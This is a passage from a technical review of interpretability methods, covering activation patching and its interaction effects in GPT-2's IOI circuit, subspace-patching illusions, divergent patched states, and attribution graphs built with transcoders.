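|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
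| GPT-2 small | Gender bias | 0.603 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | 0.513 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, unrelated names | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium | IOI, unrelated names | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Greater-Than | 0.10 |

The number of changed words is only a rough guide, because the formula depends on how far the activations move and how curved the later computation is. Greater-Than prompts usually differ from their corrupted versions only in the last two digits of the starting year, yet the correlation is about as low as for IOI with unrelated names. These low values may exaggerate the disagreement about important heads, because the correlation is computed over all heads, including the many with almost no effect, whose order is nearly arbitrary.

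Interactions are much rarer in compiled Tracr models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these models and in 99 of them found essentially no interaction for any component or pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was still zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually just add. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that a circuit-discovery method can handle interactions in a trained model.

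### How the two effects rank the IOI heads

The disagreement about important heads in GPT-2 small is large. The table shows results for four heads from the IOI circuit, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts with unrelated names. Ranks run from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful).

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
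| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

In Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiment with random names, restoring a name-mover head helps performance far more than restoring an S-inhibition head. But with noising, corrupting name-mover head 9.9 in the clean run hurts performance only a little, while corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 hurts it more than corrupting any other head.

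Neither ranking is the correct one. A researcher who kept the top 26 heads by denoising would lose eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, keeping only 5.5. The top 26 by noising include all nine but leave out some of the heads that copy names, such as name-mover head 9.6, which ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising.

Choosing similar prompts so that the interaction disappears also hides the induction heads, because their contribution consists almost entirely of interaction. With the names swapped, the two rankings nearly match, but all four induction heads, including 5.5, fall outside the top 26 under noising.

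The PIE also varies widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation was larger than the size of its mean, so the average effect of these heads poorly predicts their effect on any one pair.

### Patching several components together

INT describes how a component interacts with the whole of the rest of the model. To find out whether two particular components interact, we can noise them separately and then together. If E is the loss from noising, then

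E(A and B) = E(A) + E(B) + X(A, B),

where X is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the cross-interaction. It equals the effect of A with B ablated minus the effect of A with B intact. For the two Greater-Than MLPs, X is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216.

The signs of X and INT are easy to confuse. In the AND circuit, noising A, B or both lowers the output by 1, so X = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, although INT is +1. In the OR circuit, noising either alone has no effect and noising both lowers the output by 1, so X is +1 and INT is −1. INT is positive if a component has a larger effect when the rest of the model is clean, while X is positive if it has a larger effect when its partner is ablated.

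The pairwise measure distinguishes relationships that INT does not. Induction heads and negative name-mover heads both have positive INT, but S-inhibition head 8.6 has a cross-interaction of −0.503 with induction head 5.5 and +0.630 with negative name-mover head 10.7. The negative value is what one would expect if 8.6 depends on the signal from 5.5. The other value is positive because much of the harm that 10.7 does depends on 8.6. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated 8.6, the effect of 10.7 shrank from −1.25 to −0.62.

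For larger sets, the sum needs an extra term for every group of two or more components, so single-component scores are not enough to predict what a whole circuit does. For example, replacing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with their values from prompts with unrelated names lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, while replacing only the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered it by 4.75. Replacing only the circuit's heads lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts cannot explain the result. Shi and colleagues had seen something similar when they removed edges.

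The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so they were helping. When the circuit had already been ablated, ablating them raised the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing towards the wrong name. Whether these heads help or harm therefore depends on the state of the circuit.

### The states that single-component patching reaches

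Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask which interactions a patching experiment could have detected in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Suppose patching head B changes the logit difference by 0.5. Researchers who reuse that number when describing the rest of a circuit assume that B would still contribute 0.5 if an upstream head A changed. Patching one head at a time generally cannot test that assumption.

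Let a and b be single numbers that summarise the outputs of A and B, with clean values a₀ and b₀. Suppose B depends on A through b = ma + c. If we patch A and let B recompute, every state lies on this line. If we patch B, A keeps its clean value, so every state lies on the line a = a₀. Patching one component at a time therefore only produces states on these two lines.

Now take any hypothesis about how the output depends on a and b, and add a multiple of

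g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c).

This term is zero on both lines, so the old and new hypotheses predict the same result for every single-component patch. For example, suppose a₀ = 0, c = 0 and m = ½. Patching A to 1 moves B to ½, so g = 1 × (½ − ½) = 0. Patching B to 1 leaves A at 0, so g = 0. Patching both to 1 gives g = 1 × (1 − ½) = ½, so the two hypotheses predict different results.

The number of terms that single-component patches miss grows quickly with the number of components. Kadu and colleagues consider all polynomials up to degree 3. With two components, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients, and single-component patches can determine only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30% of the dimensions undetermined. With five components, the patches can determine only 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, leaving 71.4% of the dimensions undetermined.

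These figures assume that the connections are exactly linear. If the connection is a normalisation step, the simplest invisible term has degree 5, and for the softmax and gated connections analysed, no polynomial term is completely invisible. Real networks also deviate from any fitted line, so an interaction is unlikely to be completely invisible. The practical risk is that its effect is too faint to detect.

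Kadu and colleagues measured this in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, covering five tasks. Each run summarised the outputs of two attention layers by how far they push towards the correct answer over a competing one. They estimated the line from the recorded states and calculated g both for patching one layer at a time and for patching both together.

Patching one component at a time detected every cubic term at least slightly in all 185 runs, but in 171 of them the mean square of g was more than ten times as large under joint patching. Since joint patching might make many kinds of term more visible, g was also compared with 200 random polynomials in each run. In 180 runs, the gain from joint patching was larger for g than for 95% of the random polynomials.

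This is good evidence that single-component patching only weakly constrains these interactions, but not that the models contain them. The calculation used only internal states, except that it excluded runs whose output barely varied. Many runs also shared prompts, and Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data.

### The four-point test

Finding out whether an effect carries over requires two more runs for each pair of replacement values. Write Y(u, v) for the output when A is set to u and B to v, with 0 standing for a component's clean output. Kadu and colleagues define the four-point transport contrast as

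T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

The last two terms give B's effect when A is clean, which ordinary patching measures. The first two terms give B's effect after A has changed. Ordinary patching measures neither of these terms, because B recomputes when only A is patched. To get them, the experimenter has to run the model twice with A changed, once with B held at its clean output and once with B set to v.

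As a made-up example, suppose the clean logit difference is 3.0 and patching B lowers it to 2.7. Changing A while holding B at its clean output gives 2.2. If changing both gives 1.9, then T = 1.9 − 2.2 − 2.7 + 3.0 = 0, and B's effect is −0.3 whether or not A is changed. If changing both gives 2.1 instead, B's effect is only −0.1 when A is also changed, and T = 0.2.

Kadu and colleagues ran the test on the connection from S-inhibition to name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. They paired the four S-inhibition heads with the three name-mover heads on three prompts, and 31 of the 36 combinations passed their filter. In the median combination, the name-mover head's effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, taking the root mean square over 256 joint states. The largest change in any single state had a median of 17.4% across combinations.

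They then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The two criteria for a small contrast were a median below 0.10 logits and a median below 1% of the full range of the name-mover head's effect, and all eight templates met both. These limits are looser than they may seem. The typical effect in the original runs was about 0.32 logits, so the first limit is nearly a third of it. The full range was about 6.5 times the typical effect, so the second limit is about 6.5% of the typical effect.

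The replication also had to compare these heads with control heads from the first four layers, but most of the control contrasts were too close to numerical noise for the comparison to count under the registered rules. Those rules required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues still describe the result as exploratory.

The small contrast is consistent with the IOI circuit hypothesis, in which S-inhibition heads work by changing where name-mover heads attend. The test sets the name-mover head's output directly, which blocks that route, so it shows only that later layers combine the two set outputs almost additively. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads recompute, which is probably one reason they found much larger interactions involving S-inhibition heads. When *Every Ablation Is a Dose* re-measured 81 downstream directions after changing an upstream signal, the contributions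 of 68 varied reliably, and nearly linearly, with the size of the change.

A model fitted to single-component data cannot replace the extra runs. Kadu and colleagues predicted T with a cubic polynomial fitted to such data, and the median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero every time.

### When to patch jointly and what to report

Patching a single component is enough to support a claim about that component on the tested prompts, with the rest of the model in a stated condition. Joint patches are needed for claims that several components produce a behaviour together or that one component's effect will survive a change to another, and for any group of components that seem to do the same job. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating the IOI circuit's eleven name-mover and backup heads together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, while their separate effects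 added up to 0.67. The effects of a random set of eleven heads were roughly additive, so the excess was not just a result of ablating many heads at once.

Comparing noising with denoising takes little compute and can reveal components that interact with others, but agreement between the two doesn't rule out interactions. Backup head 11.2 had almost the same effect by both methods, −0.359 and −0.361, but its noising effect changed to +0.24 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name-mover heads.

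Testing every combination is feasible for a short list of components. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) did this for ten IOI heads, which have 1,024 subsets, in about 21 minutes on a single CPU. Induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 7.3 cooperated most strongly, while heads with the same role were mostly redundant. Each additional head doubles the number of subsets, so testing them all soon becomes impractical.

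*Slaying the Hydra* instead trains a search method, JuntaLearner, on the effects of whole sets of heads. It starts with large sets, which can reveal joint effects, and gradually moves to smaller ones to separate the heads within them. On all three models tested, this worked better than training only on single heads. It was only slightly better than exact single-head noising: across 15 combinations of model and task, the default version scored 0.65 for the damage done by removing its circuits, compared with 0.64 for single-head noising. Its practical advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97.

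Holding later components at their clean values, which corrected the ranking of the name-mover heads and their backups, did not help consistently either. Holding all eligible components fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but less faithful. Holding components fixed seems more useful for testing a particular suspicion than as a default setting.

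A report of a joint patch should give the joint effect alongside the separate effects, and say whether later components were recomputed or held fixed. It should also give the range of replacement values, because unequal ranges can distort comparisons between methods. Kadu and colleagues found that joint patching appeared unusually weak at detecting at least one term in 105 of 185 runs when single-component patches extended beyond the donor values and joint patches did not. After they matched the ranges, this happened in only nine runs. For contrasts close to zero, they also recommend repeating the runs with a different batch size to measure numerical noise.

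*Slaying the Hydra* recommends reporting a whole circuit's faithfulness together with how much removing the circuit damages its own task and how much it damages other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients matched the strongest methods on damage to the intended task in four of five tasks. But on three tasks, removing the circuits it found damaged the other tasks more on average than the intended one, and the same heads repeatedly ranked near the top for different tasks.

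## When the patched state is one the model would not produce

A patch usually takes its replacement value from a real run, but the model may never produce that value alongside the activations the patch leaves unchanged. Suppose a model's states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the second coordinate of the first state with that of the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that the only convex shapes in which such a replacement always gives a point inside the shape are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

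Later layers may respond to an unnatural state through a pathway that no natural input uses. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that assigns an input to class A when the sum of its three hidden units is positive. Each unit stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Natural class-A states activate the first or second unit, and natural class-B states activate none. Adding the difference between the two class averages to the example's two class-B states moves both into class A. One then has a sum of 0.25 through the first unit, as a natural class-A state might. The other has a sum of 0.5 that comes entirely from the third unit, which stays at zero on all natural inputs. A researcher who looked only at the output would count both patches as successes.

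The harm can also appear only when the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a contextual input and a third class to the same network. When the contextual input is between 0.75 and 1, the second patched state falls into the third class, although no natural state would. At lower values, the patch appears to work as intended.

### The subspace illusion

A component can hold several variables at once, so researchers often patch only one direction in its activations. For a unit vector v, the patched state is

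h_patched = h_base + [(h_source − h_base) · v] v.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find v, the direction whose patch best produces the predicted change in output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can find such a direction in a part of the network that plays no role in the behaviour.

Suppose the state has two coordinates. The first varies with the input, but later layers read only the second, which is zero on every input. Let the base state be (−1, 0), the source state (1, 0), and the output equal to the second coordinate. The two states differ by √2 along v = (1, 1)/√2, so patching along v adds √2v = (1, 1) to the base state.

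| What the patch replaces | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only the part along v | (0, 1) | 1 |

The patch changes the output even though neither coordinate carried the behaviour. The first coordinate differs between the inputs, and the patch turns that difference into a change in the second. If v makes an angle θ with the first axis, the second coordinate changes by 2 cos θ sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the strongest effect in this space would therefore pick the 45-degree direction.

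Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. This MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name-mover heads, which receive a position signal from the S-inhibition heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it did not contribute significantly to IOI. Its output weights map 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in these hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then patched between prompts that introduce the two names in opposite orders. A fall of 100% in the logit difference means the model no longer prefers either name, and a larger fall means it prefers the wrong one.

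| Patch at the last token | Fall in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Only the part of it that the output weights read | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Only the part of it that the name-mover heads read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching along the MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that later weights map to zero is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both tests. This makes sense because everything that earlier layers pass on at that token goes through the residual stream, whereas a signal can bypass the MLP. However, the part of the stream that the name-mover heads read is only a proxy for the part that later weights use, since other later components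 read the rest.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave an MLP random weights and ran DAS on its hidden values. Adding the resulting change to the real MLP's output reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction did. This is strong evidence that the effect depends on where the MLP is and not on anything it has learned.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They reproduced Makelov et al.'s main result, flipping about 70% of answers with a residual-stream direction and 4% with an MLP direction, so the disagreement is mostly about interpretation.

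One objection is that the test can reject an uncontroversial direction. Makelov and colleagues described a toy network with hidden units (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, in which the third unit carries the input. The component of that unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along this shorter vector, the output is 1.8, compared with 5 when they patch the third unit itself, so by this test the third unit is illusory too.

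The calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than unit length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales such vectors to unit length. Rescaling changes the patched hidden state to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, which removes their objection, although they argue that it would strengthen it. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, since this network has only one output and therefore only one direction that affects it. The toy network is too small for the test to distinguish the two directions.

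Their more general point is sound. Natural activations vary partly in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable may also have an ignored part. Before dismissing a direction because it has such a part, one has to check how much of the effect remains after removing that part.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence weak, because the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer, as when a probability moves from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference in this experiment was about 3.3, so a fall of nearly half is much larger than the one in their example. Several heads share the position signal, so one component would rarely flip the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues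 trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only returns the source prompt's answer. The IOI directions, by contrast, worked on new names, objects and sentence templates.

Researchers still disagree about whether the MLP direction reveals real structure. The MLP might contain two directions that both carry the position signal and normally cancel. If so, the patch disturbs only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of their toy network makes the illusory direction look like the one that carries the signal. They still find cancellation unlikely, because it would have to occur in almost every MLP between two communicating components. Either way, the MLP as a whole does not move the model towards the other name, so the effect of one direction is poor evidence that the MLP belongs in the circuit.

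### How common divergence is and what reduces it

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three interventions on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features), and applying a version of DAS. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing the vectors in one set with those in another. Their baseline was the distance between natural vectors and the natural vectors that a perfect intervention would have produced. The distances for all three interventions exceeded this baseline, including for ones that changed behaviour as intended.

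Some divergence from the states a model naturally produces is harmless. If later layers read only the sum of two coordinates, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 does not change their output. Similarly, if only the sign of a variable matters, replacing 0.9 with 0.2 leaves the output the same, even though it may create a combination with other variables that never occurs naturally. Neither case undermines a claim about what the later layers compute as a whole, but both could mislead someone studying a single unit inside those layers, which might respond to one coordinate and not the other.

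Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the training of DAS to reduce divergence. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states whose variables have the values the patch should produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty lowered the earth mover's distance without making the patches less successful.

They also tried a version of the penalty without the usual training on outputs, in a small network that sorts synthetic vectors into ten classes. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and success stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across the runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in success on the new classes. However, the method has to use the hypothesis to choose which natural states to average, and a smaller distance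 does not guarantee that the patched state avoids unnatural routes through the network.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS can be seen as using a map. It rotates the activations, replaces some of the new coordinates, and rotates back. The definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, does not require the map to be a rotation. Any reversible function would do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under five conditions:

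- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can match the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives the right answers.

The proof covers interventions that use values produced by some input or by an earlier intervention of the same kind. Roughly speaking, each hidden state identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can perform the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. It can compute the algorithm's variables from the hidden state and then select a state that leads to the required output.

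Sutter and colleagues tested this on IOI with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm finds the repeated name, then outputs the other one. With flexible non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models perfectly. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, which had not learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes a network that gives the right answers. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

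The theorem establishes that a perfect map exists, but not that one can learn it from limited data. When training and test prompts used different names, the learned maps failed on the test prompts. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, though it cannot prove that a map is faithful. The objection also has little force against patching whole heads, which doesn't involve fitting a map.

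Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting maps to linear ones when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody then knew of a variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks provide examples. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps also connect unrelated features, for instance making the gender of a subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. Pure rotations were too restrictive for some of the paper's tasks, while more expressive linear maps made spurious connections more likely.

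### Checking a patched state

The simplest check on a direction is to compare its effect with that of patching the whole component at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes this comparison for learned patches and notes that even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than the whole stream. A larger effect is therefore a reason for caution but does not prove the direction spurious, especially since opposing signals can cancel in a whole-component patch. Removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore, as Makelov and colleagues did, helps to distinguish spurious directions from valid ones.

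Comparing patched states with natural ones takes more care. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched states in Gemma 3 had 0.91 to 1.10 times the length of the originals, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. Patched states at a neighbouring control position had drifted about as far, but patching there had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence that general disruption does not explain the effect, although the same amount of drift could, at one position but not the other, activate a pathway the model does not normally use. Comparing lengths alone would also miss the two-dimensional illusion, where the patched state (0, 1) is exactly as long as the natural states.

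A better measure takes into account which directions normally vary. *reward-lens* uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)],

where a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural ones. Movement along a direction that hardly ever varies counts heavily, as it should. But the library flags any activation with D above 2, and in 768 dimensions a typical sample from a normal distribution has a D of about 28. Used as written, that threshold would flag nearly every natural state, so it is safer to compare D with its values on held-out natural runs. The library then labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two responses. A large effect is also what a correct hypothesis predicts, so the label is at most a reason to investigate.

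Choosing subspaces that vary independently also helps, because values from different inputs then combine more naturally. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patches partly for this reason. In the two-dimensional illusion, by contrast, the natural projections on (1, 1) and (−1, 1) always have opposite signs, and the patch makes them equal.

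Varying the size of the change can show when a patch activates an unusual pathway. Kadu and colleagues set a component's output a fraction α of the way from its clean value to its donor value, with α above 1 going beyond the donor. If we do the same with the class-B state that used the third unit, the score stays at 0 until α reaches ⅔, then rises to 0.5 at α = 1. The sudden start shows that something has switched on, and recording which units are active identifies it as the third unit. A smooth response is less informative. In the two-dimensional illusion, the output equals α, so the effect grows linearly from the smallest change. Effects that appear only above α = 1 are weak evidence about normal operation, as are effects from experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

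## What a complete computational graph adds

Path patching requires a researcher to suspect a connection before testing it. Automatic searches such as ACDC test every edge, but their nodes are whole heads and MLPs, so they can show that an MLP matters but not what it computes. This is true of the later MLPs that GPT-2 small needs for IOI.

Researchers can build an attribution graph before proposing a mechanism. The graph splits the computation on one prompt into much smaller units and traces every route between them that it can represent. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The method doesn't need a corrupted prompt, but it requires training a second network first.

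### Transcoders and the replacement model

Single MLP neurons often respond to many unrelated things, which makes them awkward to use as nodes in a computational graph. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using many more units, called features. Only a few features are active on any token, so people can often work out what each one responds to.

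For an MLP with input x and output y, the transcoder computes

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x) and ŷ = W_dec a,

where a lists the feature activations and ŷ is the reconstruction of y. Each row of the encoder W_enc determines what one feature responds to, and each column of the decoder W_dec determines what that feature writes. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds the feature's threshold. Training minimises the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a penalty on active features. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, describes what a layer's activations contain and not how the MLP computes them.

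Ameisen and colleagues mostly use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ l.

A cross-layer transcoder shortens the graph when a model repeats the same information at layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path with seven steps of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaced them all with features in layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. The shorter path can be misleading, though. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph hides it.

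Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 GPU to train one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version. Researchers can then use the same transcoder on any number of prompts.

A replacement model uses the transcoder's reconstructions in place of all the MLP outputs and leaves attention unchanged. Each layer's reconstruction error changes the input to the next layer, so the errors compound. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, a model that disagrees with the original half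 the time can't be relied on to show how the original handles a particular prompt.

The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, with two changes:

1. They add an error term to every layer at every token position, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction.
2. They fix the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation steps at the values these have in the original model on that prompt.

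With the error terms included, the local model's output matches the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the one input, because the error terms are specific to it. The error terms guarantee the match however bad the transcoder is, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

### From one prompt to a graph

The graph has a node for each token embedding, each active feature at each position, each error term, and each likely output token. Fixing the attention patterns makes each head's output a linear function of what it copies. Only the features' own thresholds remain non-linear, so the input to a feature is simply a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

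A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s. The weight w(s→t) adds up every linear route from what s writes to what t reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. One backward pass from t gives all the edges into it, so the cost grows with the number of active features.

The calculation resembles attribution patching, but in the local replacement model the edges into a feature are exact and add up to the feature's input.

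A node can also affect the output through other nodes. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target. If Â is the matrix of these shares, then

B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other. Â covers direct edges, Â² covers paths of two edges, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

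For example, a graph might have three nodes: an embedding E, a feature F and an output logit T. E contributes 2 to F, which is above F's threshold, so F has an activation of 2. The weight from F to T is 1.5, so F contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to T. E also contributes 1 to T directly, through an attention head, which brings T's total to 4. F therefore supplies 0.75 of T's input, which is its influence on T, and E supplies the other 0.25 directly. E also supplies all of F's input, so E's influence on T is 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1. The two influences add up to more than 1 because the 0.75 that passes through F counts toward both.

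Because influence is computed from absolute values, a node with high influence doesn't necessarily support the answer. If one node contributes +5 to a logit and another −4, their shares are 0.56 and 0.44, and both count as influential although they nearly cancel. To see whether a node supports the answer, one also has to look at the signs of the edges.

### Measuring what is unexplained

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. It can contribute much of a feature's activation, and the graph cannot trace that contribution any further back. Two scores measure how much the graph relies on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the token embeddings and passes only through features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence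 on the output.

Suppose that in the three-node example an error node R supplies 0.5 of F's input and E supplies only 1.5, so E's share of F falls to 0.75. The replacement score is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.81, and the remaining 0.19 starts at R. In the completeness score, T scores 1 because it has no direct input from R, and F scores 0.75. Their weights are 1 and 0.75, so the average is (1 + 0.5625) / 1.75 = 0.89. Completeness is higher because it still counts the well-explained steps in a path that starts at an error node, while the replacement score excludes the whole path.

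The gap can be large. For a patent-office phrase that ends in "telephone", the cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. In both graphs, about four-fifths of the typical important node's input came from features or embeddings. But even in the cross-layer graph, nearly two-fifths of the influence on the output could not be traced back to the prompt.

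A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it before reading it. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes, which together account for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of what is left. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. If the removed nodes count as errors, completeness falls by about 20%. The table shows the trade-off for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym.

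| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a diagram of the groups. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts such as features for "this is a maths problem". The published diagram therefore explains less of the computation than the graph's scores indicate.

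### Routes that nobody had proposed

The graph is most useful for finding parallel routes and intermediate steps. In the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Another runs from the name to basketball features, which also lower the logit for "football". Someone who patched only the name's token positions could find the second route and never look for the first.

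Addition gives a clearer case of an unexpected intermediate step. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum with different levels of precision. Features that Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features lie between those for the separate numbers and those for the sum. One of them responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9.

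A short argument shows why the features need such a step. The input to a feature is a sum of a part p that depends on the first number and a part q that depends on the second. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. No single step can produce a general feature for a sum, so the network needs an intermediate step. The argument also applies to ordinary neurons that add their inputs and apply a threshold.

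These routes are still hypotheses. The graph describes the local replacement model, and only interventions on the original model can confirm that it uses the same routes. The feature labels are uncertain too. Even in arithmetic, where the researchers could check every pair of two-digit numbers, they made many mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text alone. For example, they first thought the feature for 6 and 9 represented a sum that ends in 5.

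Several groups have repeated the method on open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe a public library that supports models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and a separate library from EleutherAI. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the claim that cross-layer transcoders can find structure with little human guidance. It also reports hints that different sparse models may break the same mechanism into different parts.

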